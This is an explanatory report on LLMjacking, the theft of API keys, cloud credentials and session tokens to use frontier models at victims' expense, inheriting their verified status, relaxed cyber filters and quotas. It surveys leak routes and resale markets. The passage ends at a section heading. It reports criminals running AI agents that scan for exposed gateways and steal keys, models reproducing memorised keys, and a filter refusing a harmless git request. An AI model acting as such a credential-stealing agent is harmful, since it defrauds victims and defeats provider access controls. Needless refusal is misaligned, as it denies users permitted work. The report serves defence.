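# Stolen API credentials as a way around frontier model access controls and usage policies

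## What an API key proves, and which rules depend on it

Frontier AI models are the most capable available at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers run their strongest models on their own servers or a cloud company's, and customers send text over the internet and get text back. Because the model stays on the server, the developer can decide who uses it and for what. It can ask customers for identity documents, cap their usage, keep some models for approved organisations and ban anyone who breaks its usage policy. The developer applies most of these rules to accounts.

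An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another. An API key is a secret string, sent with each request, that identifies the account to serve and bill. Anyone who copies the key can send requests that the provider will treat as coming from the customer of record, the person or organisation it has on file. Security firms call this unauthorised use LLMjacking, or token jacking. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes a case observed by the security company Sysdig, in which intruders took cloud credentials from a system running vulnerable software. They had a script that could test credentials against ten AI services, and they apparently meant to sell the access while the owner of the cloud account paid. The victim in such a case mostly loses money, but the intruder also gains whatever approvals the provider gave the victim, which is a problem for anyone who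 relies on accounts to control the use of frontier AI.

### Three routes to a hosted model

The simplest way to access a model is through the developer's own API. The customer opens an account, creates a key in a web console and gives it to a program. An organisation can divide its account into compartments (called workspaces at Anthropic and projects at OpenAI), each with its own keys, limits and model permissions.

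Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to other developers' models through their cloud platforms. A program using one of these models presents a cloud credential, which is a key or login for the platform, and the charges go on the cloud bill. For Claude, Anthropic's family of models, AWS (Amazon's cloud business) accepts the same kinds of credential as it does for its other services, including a pair of strings in a settings file. A stolen cloud credential may therefore give access to the victim's storage and servers as well as a language model. In 2024 cloud customers had to request access to each model before running it. Brucato called this "more of a speed bump" than a barrier, because the platform approved some requests automatically and required only a small form for others.

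Most people know the third route, a web application such as ChatGPT or its desktop and phone versions. After a person logs in, perhaps with a password and a code from a phone, the service stores a session token in the browser or app. The browser or app sends that token with every later request, so the person does not have to log in each time. Some products accept all three routes. Anthropic's *Authentication* guide for Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, lists an ordinary Claude login, a developer account and a cloud provider as options.

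### One request, step by step

In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe what usually happens when someone uses a web application. The server validates the credential, identifies the matching account and checks that account's permissions and limits before passing the prompt to the model. It then returns the answer and records the usage against the account. A developer's key works in much the same way.

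The details in the table come from the refusals listed in OpenAI's *Error codes* and Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. Providers may run the checks in the middle rows in a different order.

| Step | What the server does | Grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | Reads the key or token in the request | The key is malformed, revoked or expired |
| Account | Finds the organisation and its project or workspace | The key belongs to another organisation or project |
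| Origin | Checks where the request comes from | Unsupported country, or an address outside the customer's own list |
| Permission | Checks whether this key may use this model | No permission for the model |
| Quota and credit | Compares use with the account's limits | Too many requests, no credit left, or a spending limit reached |
| Filters | Check the prompt and the answer for prohibited content | Suspected breach of policy |
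| Billing and logging | Counts the text processed and files a request number | None |

Filters can act late. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company's checks for suspicious cybersecurity activity can return an error after part of the answer has reached the customer.

Providers charge by the token (a small chunk of text, unrelated to session tokens). According to Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, many providers set no cap on an account's consumption and bill at the end of a cycle. OpenAI, however, also sells prepaid credit and enforces monthly spending limits that customers choose to set. Logs also vary in what they record. When Brucato examined AWS in 2024, its standard activity log recorded that somebody had called a model and from which network address, but it left out the prompt and the answer unless the customer had turned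 on further logging.

### Possession without identity

The server does not identify the person typing at any point in this sequence. Engineers call a key that works this way a bearer credential. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for sending bearer tokens, defines a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use in every way that any other possessor can. The holder does not have to prove control of a separate cryptographic key, so the standard requires people to protect the token wherever they store or send it. According to OpenAI's *API Overview*, its API accepts bearer credentials, and Anthropic's API keys work the same way.

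Amazon's method is a partial exception. A program that calls AWS normally uses its secret key to sign each request and never sends the key itself, so an eavesdropper can't capture it. But a thief who copies the key from a file can sign requests just as well as its owner, so for access control it is also a bearer credential.

Tying an API key to a named person does not prove who is using it. Anthropic's *Authentication* distinguishes personal keys, which carry one user's roles and permissions, from service account keys, which belong to a piece of automated work. An older type, the workspace key, acts as "no one". Anthropic prefers the first two because they stop working when the organisation removes the user or service account behind them. That helps with housekeeping and later investigation, but if a stranger uses an engineer's personal key, the log will show the engineer's name.

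### What the holder inherits

The provider treats anyone who holds the credential as the customer of record. How useful this is to a thief depends on the account and, to a surprising degree, on which of its keys they stole.

Verified status is the clearest case. OpenAI requires verification for certain models and features, and approval applies to a particular account, organisation or workspace (*API Organization Verification*). Someone at the customer completes the process once, in a browser, using documents. Programs that later call the API do not repeat it, so a thief with a stolen key does not have to either. In IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025), the analyst Avivah Litan pointed out that the scheme verified organisations, not individual users.

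Verified customers can get access to restricted models and looser filters. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers for security professionals. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis, Red Team Access covers developing working exploits and authorised break-in tests, and Specialized Access covers tests on systems like power grids. Anthropic loosens its cyber safeguards to suit the work in each tier, and the programme includes its Mythos models, which are among its most capable. According to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*, the organisation receives the approval, but it takes effect only in the workspaces that the organisation assigns to the programme. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak, and tells API customers to use a credential from the project where they enabled it. At Daybreak's higher level, OpenAI reduces cyber refusals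 on its GPT-6.1 Terra model for approved users and projects. What a thief can do with a customer's stolen key can therefore depend greatly on which workspace or project the key belongs to.

For tightly restricted models, a copied key is often useless by itself. OpenAI tells customers to set up a list of permitted network addresses before they use GPT-6 Cyber, a model whose cyber capabilities it rates "Critical", the more severe of the two ratings that bring extra safeguards. A key copied to a machine elsewhere should then fail, although an intruder inside the customer's network could still use it. Anthropic requires customers to turn off API keys for Red Team and Specialized Access. For Defense Access it allows only keys that expire within seven days, and from December 15, 2026 it will allow none, which pushes customers towards short-lived tokens. The keys most likely to leak are ordinary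 ones. They give access, with the standard filters in place, to models that any paying customer may use, many of which are at or near the frontier.

A stolen key also lets the thief use the victim's quota. OpenAI applies its rate limits to the organisation, not to each user, so the thief and the victim's staff share the same quota. Even a default quota can be large. In 2024, the default for Claude 2 on AWS was 500,000 tokens a minute in each region.

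Customers with confidential work can arrange zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep their prompts or the model's answers. A thief using such a customer's key gets the same privacy, so investigators have less to read afterwards. OpenAI partly makes up for this by adding checks on these customers' individual requests. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme to accept retention, except organisations that already hold an exemption for certain models.

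Regional restrictions depend only partly on the key. OpenAI refuses requests that come from unsupported countries, regardless of the account's home country, so a key stolen from an American firm does not by itself work from a blocked country. The holder must first send the traffic through a machine elsewhere or buy access from a relay service, a reseller that forwards requests through a pool of accounts or keys. The holder does inherit the customer's registered address and any eligibility that OpenAI or Anthropic granted because of it.

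### Three kinds of control, and filters

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which AI companies have borrowed from banking, verify who a customer is before or during service. OpenAI may compare a company's details with official business or tax records, and it asks individuals for a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organisation. Anthropic requires more for riskier access. An in-house team applying for Red Team Access must show evidence of its security programme and its members' skill, and Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. All these checks examine the applicant, so their later value depends on the applicant and the user still being the same party.

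Account-level monitoring detects misuse from the pattern of an account's activity over time, and the provider responds with warnings, limits or bans. For example, five hundred questions about software flaws in one night are more suspicious than a single question, especially from an account that normally summarises invoices. OpenAI's cyber safeguards work partly this way, and OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation's access to the model when suspicious traffic passes a threshold. If the customer labels each of its end users with a "safety identifier", OpenAI can suspend one user instead. *Safety best practices* recommends these labels but does not require them, and because the customer's software supplies them, a thief who writes the requests can omit or invent them. *Safety checks* also warns that an entire organisation can lose access after repeated violations, so a thief's misuse could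 lead OpenAI to suspend the organisation whose key was stolen.

Compute-based governance uses computing power, and records of who rents it, to oversee how people develop and use AI. Training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialised chips, which few companies make and which are hard to hide. Governments can therefore restrict chip sales, make developers report training runs above a certain size, or ask cloud companies to record who rents large clusters. A thief who rents computing power with a stolen cloud credential appears in those records under the victim's name. A thief who queries a hosted model with a stolen API key can use a frontier system without buying or renting the chips that run it.

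A request-level filter checks a single prompt or answer in the same way whoever sent the request, so a stolen key does not weaken it. However, it also stops people with innocent purposes. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes asking Claude Code for help with new configuration options in git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code, and receiving a notice that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. Verification programmes exist largely to spare legitimate specialists this treatment, but when providers relax the filter for approved accounts, they make it depend on the account again. A thief with a credential from an approved workspace therefore faces a weaker filter than ordinary customers and thieves with ordinary keys do.

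### Theft and its neighbours

Credential theft is only one way to use models without the provider's permission. Another is to open a fraudulent account, either with false details or to collect free credit. The provider's record of that customer is wrong from the start, whereas a stolen credential is linked to an accurate record of someone other than the user. Hou and colleagues mention Poison Claude, a service analysed by the identity company Okta. It offers cheap access to models by pooling promotional credit from AWS, which its operators could do without taking anything from another customer.

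Free-tier abuse can involve genuine accounts. Hou and colleagues found 513 open-source projects, 93% of them created in 2026, that turn the free allowance in AI web applications and similar products into an API for other programs. The projects draw on 64 services. Of the 1,588 separate routes they use to reach a model, 304 can select or rotate between accounts, which lets an operator with several accounts exceed the allowance meant for one person. Each request may pass every check in the table above, even though the total use breaks the rules. The same software can run on stolen session tokens, and its code alone does not show whose tokens an operator has loaded.

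Reselling a paid subscription differs from theft because the account holder agrees to it. The holder pays the provider and lets strangers use the account, usually in breach of the terms of service. An exposed self-hosted server is a machine running a downloadable model that somebody has left open to the internet. A stranger who finds it needs no credential, and no frontier developer is in a position to enforce a policy on its use. Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is much more serious than any of these. A stolen key gives access to a model on the provider's servers only while the key works, whereas a thief with the weights and enough chips can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot switch it off.

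Some cases are hard to classify as either theft or resale. Suppose an employee sells a stranger a key that the employer pays for. Nobody has broken into anything, and the seller was authorised to hold the key. The provider's terms may forbid the sale. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, for example, bars customers from sharing the access it covers with third parties or selling it to them. How long the buyer can use the key depends on its type. A personal key from Anthropic stops working when the employer removes the seller from the organisation, but an old workspace key keeps working after its creator leaves, until it expires or somebody disables it. For access control, the case belongs with theft, because the customer of record never agreed to the buyer's use and the provider doesn't know the buyer exists. It would be resale if the seller owned the account and paid the bill.

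## How credentials leak and are stolen

A program needs a copy of an API key to use it, so developers put keys in source code, settings files, phone apps and the servers that build and run software. Anyone with read access to one of these can copy the key, and because the owner still has it, nothing seems to be missing. Session tokens are stored in browsers and apps, where malware can copy them. Researchers have counted leaks from most of these places, but one count may include every string that looks like a key, while another includes only keys that worked when tested.

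### Public code

Some developers publish their keys along with their open-source code on GitHub. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, scans public commits (saved sets of changes to code) for secrets such as keys and passwords. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in public commits in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, an increase of 81%.

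Only some of those secrets give access to a frontier model. GitGuardian counted more than 130,000 leaks of keys for Hugging Face, a site for sharing downloadable models, and 6,273 for xAI, which makes the Grok models. Leaks grew 555% in a year for xAI keys and 220% for Claude keys. Many other secrets are for search tools and similar services that developers connect to a model, and a thief can't use those to query the model itself.

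GitGuardian's software recognises the keys of well-known services by their format. Where the format is distinctive, the company counts every match without checking whether the key works. Where false alarms are common, it counts a secret only if the first copy to appear was valid. The total therefore measures exposure and probably includes keys that had already stopped working. GitGuardian added 105 detectors in 2025, many of them for AI services. It reprocessed earlier years with its new filter for false alarms, but part of the 81% may still come from keys it would previously have classified as "generic".

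GitGuardian also retests secrets it found in earlier years. In January 2026, more than 64% of those it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked, compared with nearly 70% a year earlier. Many owners, then, do not replace leaked secrets. GitGuardian says this is because the same key often sits in several systems, and replacing it may break them. The figure is weak evidence of how long a leaked AI key lasts, because it covers secrets of every kind and few programs called commercial language models in 2022. It should be lower for AI providers that revoke leaked keys automatically, as Google has begun to do.

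AI keys leak more each year for a few reasons. GitHub blocks many commits that contain well-known types of key, but new AI companies appear before it can recognize their formats. GitGuardian cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose keys leaked 113,000 times in 2025. More people are also writing code, and 54% of GitHub's active developers in 2025 made their first commit that year. AI coding assistants may have contributed for a while. Of the commits that Claude Code helped to write in 2025, 3.2% contained a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits. Claude Code's rate peaked in the summer and fell to about the human level by December. These figures don't prove that it caused the extra leaks, since its users may have differed from other developers and its commits were about twice as long for much of the year.

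Settings files for AI tools are a newer place for leaks. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect a language model to outside tools, and the setup instructions for several popular tools include pasting a key straight into a settings file. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP settings files on public GitHub in 2025, of which 2,117 worked. The most common were for Google services, databases and search tools.

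GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of the internal code repositories that it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Outsiders can't normally read internal code, but companies sometimes leave a server open by mistake. GitGuardian found 80,000 secrets on open GitLab servers and Docker registries, which companies use to store code and packaged software, and about 10,000 of those secrets worked.

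Cloud credentials leak in public too. Truffle Security found more than 9,300 active AWS key pairs among those leaked since August 2022 (Muncaster, 2026, *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys*). Of the credentials it tested, 88% still worked. The keys included 768 that gave full control of the account (Constantin, 2026, *Researchers found 768 leaked AWS keys that still work*). Of these, 526 were root keys, which belong to the account's owner and have the widest permissions.

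### Phone apps and web pages

Some developers build an AI key into an app they release to the public. For *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference*, Fishbein (2026) and a fellow researcher searched VirusTotal, a service to which people upload files for malware checks. They found 647 different AI keys, mostly in Android apps, and about 62% were for Google's Gemini models. Only three keys still worked, all of them Gemini keys in recent uploads. Fishbein suspects that AI providers scan VirusTotal and revoke any keys they find, though many of the files were old and the keys may have expired or been replaced by their owners.

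Google created a different problem by letting an existing type of API key access Gemini. For more than a decade, it had told developers that these keys were not secrets. A website with a Google map, for example, included a key in the page so that Google could bill the right project, and any visitor could read it. When someone later turned on the Gemini API for a project, the project's existing keys could gain access to it without warning, even if one of them had been on a public page for years.

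*Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* (Leon, February 2026) describes how Truffle Security searched a November 2025 archive of public web pages and found 2,863 working keys that also opened Gemini. The archive covers only part of the web, so the real number was probably higher. The owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself, which had displayed one such key on a product's website since at least February 2023. Anyone who copied a key could run Gemini at the owner's expense and read files the owner had uploaded through the Gemini API. The developers had followed Google's instructions in treating the keys as public identifiers, but Google later made them bearer credentials for Gemini.

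Google first told Truffle Security that it had intended this behaviour, then reclassified it as a bug a week later. According to Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026), Gemini began refusing unrestricted keys on June 19, 2026, and Google planned to stop accepting the older type altogether by September. By default, the replacement keys work only with Gemini.

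### Infected computers

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, session tokens and keys from an infected computer. People often install one by accident. One user in Israel downloaded a doctored copy of the game *Hearts of Iron IV*, and the malware inside took OpenAI session data from the browser. Criminals sell the stolen data in bundles called logs and release some for free to attract subscribers.

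Okta examined one free batch posted on the messaging app Telegram on August 2, 2026. It contained data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The table shows some of the session tokens Okta found.

| Service | Different tokens | Unexpired on August 2 | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 245 |
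| Cursor (a coding assistant) | 32 | 16 | 26 |

Okta's statement that most of the machines held AI-related tokens depends on counting Google, Microsoft and Amazon tokens, which are for each company's general login and cover email, shopping and much else besides AI. Anthropic tokens, a clearer sign of AI use, appeared on about 7% of the machines.

OpenAI isn't in the table because most of its tokens use a different, encrypted format. Okta found 2,937 login tokens in that format, most of them from OpenAI. It counted 1,843 unexpired tokens across this format and a related unencrypted one.

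Working API keys were much rarer. Okta found 24, or about one for every 245 machines. They were for Gemini, OpenAI, Groq (which runs downloadable models on its own chips) and OpenRouter (which offers many developers' models through one account). Most people with infected computers were probably not programmers, which would explain the small number.

The token figures are an upper limit on what a thief could use. Okta compared each token's expiry date with the date of the dump, but a service can cancel a session before it expires, and some employers accept connections only from their own network. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), an Okta summary for general readers, calls the unexpired tokens "valid", but expiry dates alone can't establish that. The 24 API keys are firmer evidence, because the scanning software Okta used can check whether a key is live.

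A free batch of logs can show that infostealers take AI credentials from ordinary people's computers and that criminals share them, but not how many are for sale, because the sellers choose what to give away. They may keep the best logs for paying customers or release logs that those customers have already used. Okta's counts also don't separate paid subscriptions from free accounts, which are worth much less to a thief.

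A corporate developer's login can be more useful to an attacker than any single API key, because a privileged login lets the attacker create new keys, switch on more models, remove spending limits and disable alerts. Unit 42 reports that attackers get these logins through infostealers and phishing. It describes the logins as readily available on criminal marketplaces but gives no count.

### Poisoned software packages

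Programmers build software largely from other people's packages, which they download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). If an attacker gets malicious code into a popular package, the code runs on every machine that installs it. Many of those machines are automated build servers, which often hold credentials for several services.

Shai-Hulud is a family of self-spreading attacks on npm. When a developer installs an infected package, the malware steals credentials and infects other packages that the developer publishes. GitGuardian analysed the data that the second Shai-Hulud attack took from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, of which at least 3,760 still worked at the time. About 59% of the machines were build servers, and about 5% of the machines held more than 100 secrets each. A working secret appeared in roughly eight places on the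 same machine, so deleting one copy would have left the others exposed.

GitGuardian doesn't count AI keys separately in this analysis. The working secrets included 1,071 GitHub tokens, which may let a thief read a company's private code and find more keys there. Unit 42 also names Miasma, a similar npm attack, and warns that credentials from the two campaigns could supply relay services for years. It doesn't say how many AI keys either campaign took.

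In March 2026, attackers put two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, where they stayed for about 40 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Kubernetes Security* page. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway, a program that sits between a company's software and several AI providers and holds a key for each. The malicious versions could steal cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. The security company CloudSEK later obtained a dataset built from about 434,000 files that the attackers had captured, and said that the attack may have exposed more than 2,100 organisations. Far fewer organisations may have lost a working AI key.

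Google blames the attack on a criminal group called TeamPCP. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the group has since carried out large attacks on the software registries npm, PyPI and Docker Hub. TeamPCP has also published altered copies of MCP tools and planted malicious code in GitHub projects that AI coding assistants download.

### Gateways that store many keys

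Attackers can steal keys from a gateway without poisoning it if its owner has left it open to the internet. On November 13, 2026, Amazon reported that criminals were using AI agents to search for exposed gateways and other AI applications. The agents took the provider keys that these programs held, tested them and pooled the ones that worked, according to Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026). The targets included LiteLLM, the chat program Open WebUI and Dify, a tool for building AI applications. They also included One API and New API, which many relay services run on, so the thieves were apparently willing to steal from resellers as well as ordinary companies.

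The causes were mostly mundane. Some owners had never finished the installation, which let any visitor claim the program. Others had left a management page without a login or kept the default administrator password. The agents also exploited known software flaws that owners had not fixed.

Amazon learned this from decoy servers that looked like model APIs. Between October 3 and November 5, the attackers' agents used some of the decoys as their own model APIs, and so sent Amazon their instructions and records of their findings. The records described work against "hundreds of targets". This is unusually direct evidence of the attackers' aims, but as Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* points out, it comes from decoys and not from an investigation at a victim. It doesn't establish how many keys the attackers stole.

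Fishbein independently found exposed gateways in a scan of about 4,500 servers running eleven kinds of AI software. About 24% of the servers running LocalAI, which normally serves downloadable models, passed requests on to paid services such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The scan also found gateways similar to LiteLLM that showed their model lists to anyone, including one with 35 models from several developers. Fishbein took a list as proof that the stored keys worked, which may overstate how many did, because some gateways can produce the list from their own settings without contacting the provider.

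eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz ran decoys for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM, MCP servers and other AI software. Gateways such as LiteLLM can also hold cloud permissions and connections to a company's internal systems, so a thief may get more than model access. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr describes putting fake AWS credentials in settings files on decoy servers. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of them and tried each one on Amazon's AI service within ten seconds of stealing it.

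Google has described a faster and larger theft that also used AI agents. SiliconANGLE reported on September 8, 2026, that a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then combined an AI coding chatbot with written instructions to make a group of agents. The agents scanned for credentials and collected thousands of them in under six hours. They fixed their own technical problems, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's network. A person still had to break in and set up the agents, and Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. SiliconANGLE doesn't say how many of the credentials, if any, were for AI services.

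### Keys that language models have memorised

Developers train language models on large amounts of public code, some of which contains keys, and a model can sometimes reproduce a key exactly. In *Practical Secrets Extraction Against Black-Box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an outsider who sees only a model's answers can recover such keys. They trained three small open models on code containing their own keys, 100 for each of five services, and then tried to extract the keys.

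On average, the researchers recovered between 34 and 49 of every 100 keys, depending on the model. When they only asked the model to continue the code, they recovered between 28 and 44. They recovered 56 to 65 of the Google keys but only 6 to 17 of the OpenAI keys. These rates don't carry over to commercial models, because the researchers deliberately trained the small models on the code and keys that they later tried to recover. In a commercial model's training data, a leaked key is mixed in with a vast amount of other text.

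Zhao and colleagues then tested three deployed models and recovered six keys. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced two keys for DeepSeek, GPT-Codex 5.3 produced one, and Qwen3-27B produced two for DeepSeek and one for Google. All six were already on public GitHub pages. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether the keys worked. An attacker would gain little from this method over searching GitHub. It could matter more for a key that the owner had deleted from GitHub but never revoked, since the model might still reproduce it.

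### Volume, validity and privileges

| Route | What somebody counted | Share that worked | What the credentials tend to give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public GitHub code | 1,275,105 AI-service secrets in 2025 | No figure for AI keys | One service, usually as an ordinary customer |
| Public AWS keys | Over 9,300 active pairs leaked since August 2022 | 88% of credentials tested | Cloud services, up to control of the whole account |
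| App files on VirusTotal | 647 AI keys | About 0.5% | One service, most often Gemini |
| Google keys on web pages | 2,863 keys | All, when found | Gemini and the owner's uploaded files |
| One free infostealer dump | 561 Anthropic tokens; 24 working API keys | 29% of the Anthropic tokens were unexpired | A person's account, sometimes a developer's |
| Second Shai-Hulud attack | 33,185 secrets of all kinds | At least 11% | Private code, build systems and connected services |
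| Exposed gateways | No count of stolen keys | Unknown | Several AI providers at once |
| Memorised keys | 6 keys from deployed models | Untested | The same as public code |

Public code has by far the largest count of leaked credentials, but nobody has published a comparable figure for how many of its AI keys still work. The attackers Amazon watched used agents that treated any key public for more than 30 days as low-value, presumably because the provider had revoked it or other thieves had used up its credit. This fits Fishbein's results better than it fits GitGuardian's 64%, which is based mostly on non-AI secrets.

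Cloud credentials seem to last longer. In addition to the 88% that worked in Truffle Security's tests, GitGuardian found that 60% of the cloud credentials in exposed Docker registries worked, as did 47% of those on GitLab servers. The samples differ in age and origin, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable with Fishbein's. Still, an old AWS key may be more likely to give a thief lasting access to hosted models than an old key from an AI developer, if the AWS key has permission to use those models.

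None of these counts is broken down by whether the credential came from a customer with special approval, such as a member of Anthropic's or OpenAI's cyber programmes. Such customers are more likely than a student with a public project to keep their keys in private code, build servers and gateways. Researchers have counted far fewer AI keys in those places, but a single theft there could bypass more of the provider's checks.

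## From stolen credential to a running bill

A thief who has just copied a credential usually doesn't know what it gives access to. It may have expired, or its account may have no credit or no permission to use a language model. Published incident reports describe much the same sequence after a theft. The thief tests the credential, finds out which models and quotas come with it, enables more models if the account allows this, and then runs requests or passes the access to somebody else. The test costs the victim almost nothing, but later requests have cost some victims hundreds of thousands of dollars.

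### The first published case

In the Sysdig case that Brucato described in May 2024, the vulnerable software was Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. The intruders used the cloud credentials they found there to enter an AWS account and tried to run versions 2 and 3 of Claude.

The intruders' script could test ten services. Four belonged to model developers (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI), and three were the model services of the big cloud platforms. The others were MakerSuite, which was Google's tool for trying out its models, the voice company ElevenLabs, and OpenRouter. The script checked what a credential could do and how large its quota was without running any real prompts. The intruders could tell from the error messages whether a model was switched on. Where possible, they also checked whether the account's owner was recording prompts and answers.

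The script also referred to an open-source program that lets many people use a pool of model accounts without seeing the credentials. The attack included requests that appeared to come from this program, which Brucato took as a sign that the intruders wanted to make money from the access.

Sysdig estimated that an attack like this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, based on the default quota for Claude 2 (500,000 tokens a minute in each region). A thousand tokens cost $0.008 for text going into the model and $0.024 for text coming out, and Brucato took the average, $0.016. The sum assumes that the thief uses the whole quota in four regions, every minute of the day:

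500 × $0.016 × 60 minutes × 24 hours × 4 regions = $46,080

This is a worst case, and Brucato reports no actual bill. With the same quota, the total would range from $23,040 if all the tokens were input to $69,120 if all were output. A thief could have exceeded the estimate by using more regions, since AWS offered hosted models in seven at the time, though not every model in each.

### From test to traffic

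Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident response business, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) on November 2. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Mandiant had responded to several LLMjacking incidents during the year. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in the Americas and Asia Pacific. The intruders most often got in with a stolen cloud credential.

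Tests of stolen credentials have become harder to detect since 2024. One group collected API keys from public GitHub code and checked them with requests too small to set off the victims' alerts. A thief may also choose a cheap model for the test. The security site ai.rud.is (2026) describes someone who used a stolen credential to call the smallest and cheapest model in Amazon's Nova family. They may have been checking the credential before listing it for sale, finding out what else it gave access to, or simply trying to generate a large amount of text cheaply.

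After the test, intruders with a cloud credential often look for better ones. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that Mandiant saw them map the victim's cloud services across several regions and search code, databases and access logs for more credentials. Some used the permissions of one automated account to get temporary credentials for a more powerful one. One intruder started with a stolen GitHub token, read the victim's private code and then apparently exploited a flaw in software running in the cloud.

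A group that Google calls UNC6993 got into one cloud system through a misconfigured key. It also ran a web page that posed as a sign-up form for a group of LLM users. Visitors who followed the page's instructions handed over a session token.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several of the incidents, intruders switched on language model services that the organisation had not activated. A company with no AI project can therefore receive a large AI bill, and it is unlikely to have set a spending limit for a service it doesn't use. *Google Put Numbers on LLMjacking* (Duggan, 2026) describes an October case in which attackers linked their own cloud projects to the victims' billing accounts and ran a model there at the victims' expense.

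The security company Permiso found that people who obtained an exposed AWS key almost always went first to a few familiar services, to send spam, mine cryptocurrency or gain more permissions. Within six months, Amazon's hosted models had also become a top target. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google now expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptocurrency mining. Google has also begun to see some criminals specialise in breaking in while others run the relay services that sell the access.

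The person who stole the credential may therefore never send a real prompt. The provider can't easily tell that the credential has changed hands, because the buyer's requests arrive on the same account as the thief's tests and the customer's own work. In one of Google's cases, an intruder used up a company's quotas to serve the paying customers of a resale service. Brucato had warned in 2024 that exhausting a victim's quotas could stop the victim's own programs from reaching the model.

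Intruders also create new credentials while they have access, so cancelling the stolen one may not end the theft. Google found attackers using corporate users' logins to generate new access keys, and one intruder kept creating and deleting temporary accounts while checking the victim's billing page to see how much the traffic had cost. Anthropic told one individual Claude subscriber that somebody had used a stolen session to create new tokens for Claude Code, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Are Hijacking Claude Accounts and Burning Through Paid Usage*. Anthropic blamed infostealers on users' devices, although this subscriber denied having an infected computer. Another subscriber reported reaching 49% of a usage allowance in about 12 minutes.

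### How soon somebody tries a leaked key

Researchers have timed the first stage by leaking keys on purpose. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* lists such experiments going back to 2020. Most use AWS keys, which researchers can set up to report every attempted use.

Entro, which sells protection for keys and other machine credentials, deliberately leaked working AWS keys with limited permissions so that it could watch what attackers did next. Many other experiments use "canary" keys, which raise an alarm but give no access. Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild* reports that attackers first tried to explore an account an average of 17 minutes after the leak, and after nine minutes in the fastest case.

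Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public?* (2026) tested what happens when a developer makes a private GitHub repository public by mistake, a common accident. The company put a live AWS key in each of 75 throwaway repositories and made each one public for one of five periods, from 60 seconds to 12 hours, with 15 repositories per period. Nobody used any of the keys for about the first six minutes. A developer who reverses the mistake within five minutes would probably avoid misuse of the key, though the threshold is approximate because each group had so few repositories.

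In other tests, leaked credentials were used sooner. The security company Cybenari leaked a token on GitHub and saw somebody use it after 127 seconds, according to ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds*. The difference between about two minutes and 17 minutes may come from where and how each researcher leaked the key. A scanner that watches new commits to public code, for example, could miss an old repository that has just changed from private to public.

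These times include both the delay before a scanner finds the key and the delay before somebody tries it. longform.social calls the second delay the "harvest-to-validation window". It was at most ten seconds for hrbrmstr's decoys, but it can also be long. A researcher writing for the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks across the internet, planted keys in several places. Somebody tested the ones on GitHub within minutes, but a key planted elsewhere went untested for days, though a crawler may have collected it much earlier.

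The same researcher found that nearly all the attempts on the GitHub keys came from a single company. Security firms and academics scan GitHub too, so the first person to try a leaked key isn't always a criminal, and "time to first use" may understate the time to first misuse. Most of these experiments used AWS keys and recorded any attempt to use them, whether or not it involved a language model. The results could differ for an OpenAI or Anthropic key, which may be worth more to a reseller but which the developer may also revoke sooner.

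Unit 42 responded to cases in which attackers took accidentally exposed credentials and added them to a relay service within minutes. The charges reached nearly $1 million before the victim discovered and contained the theft. Unit 42 doesn't say how many cases there were or how it determined when the credentials were exposed, but the cases show that thieves can go from finding a key to serving customers with it faster than most companies could react.

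### Half a million calls in eight hours

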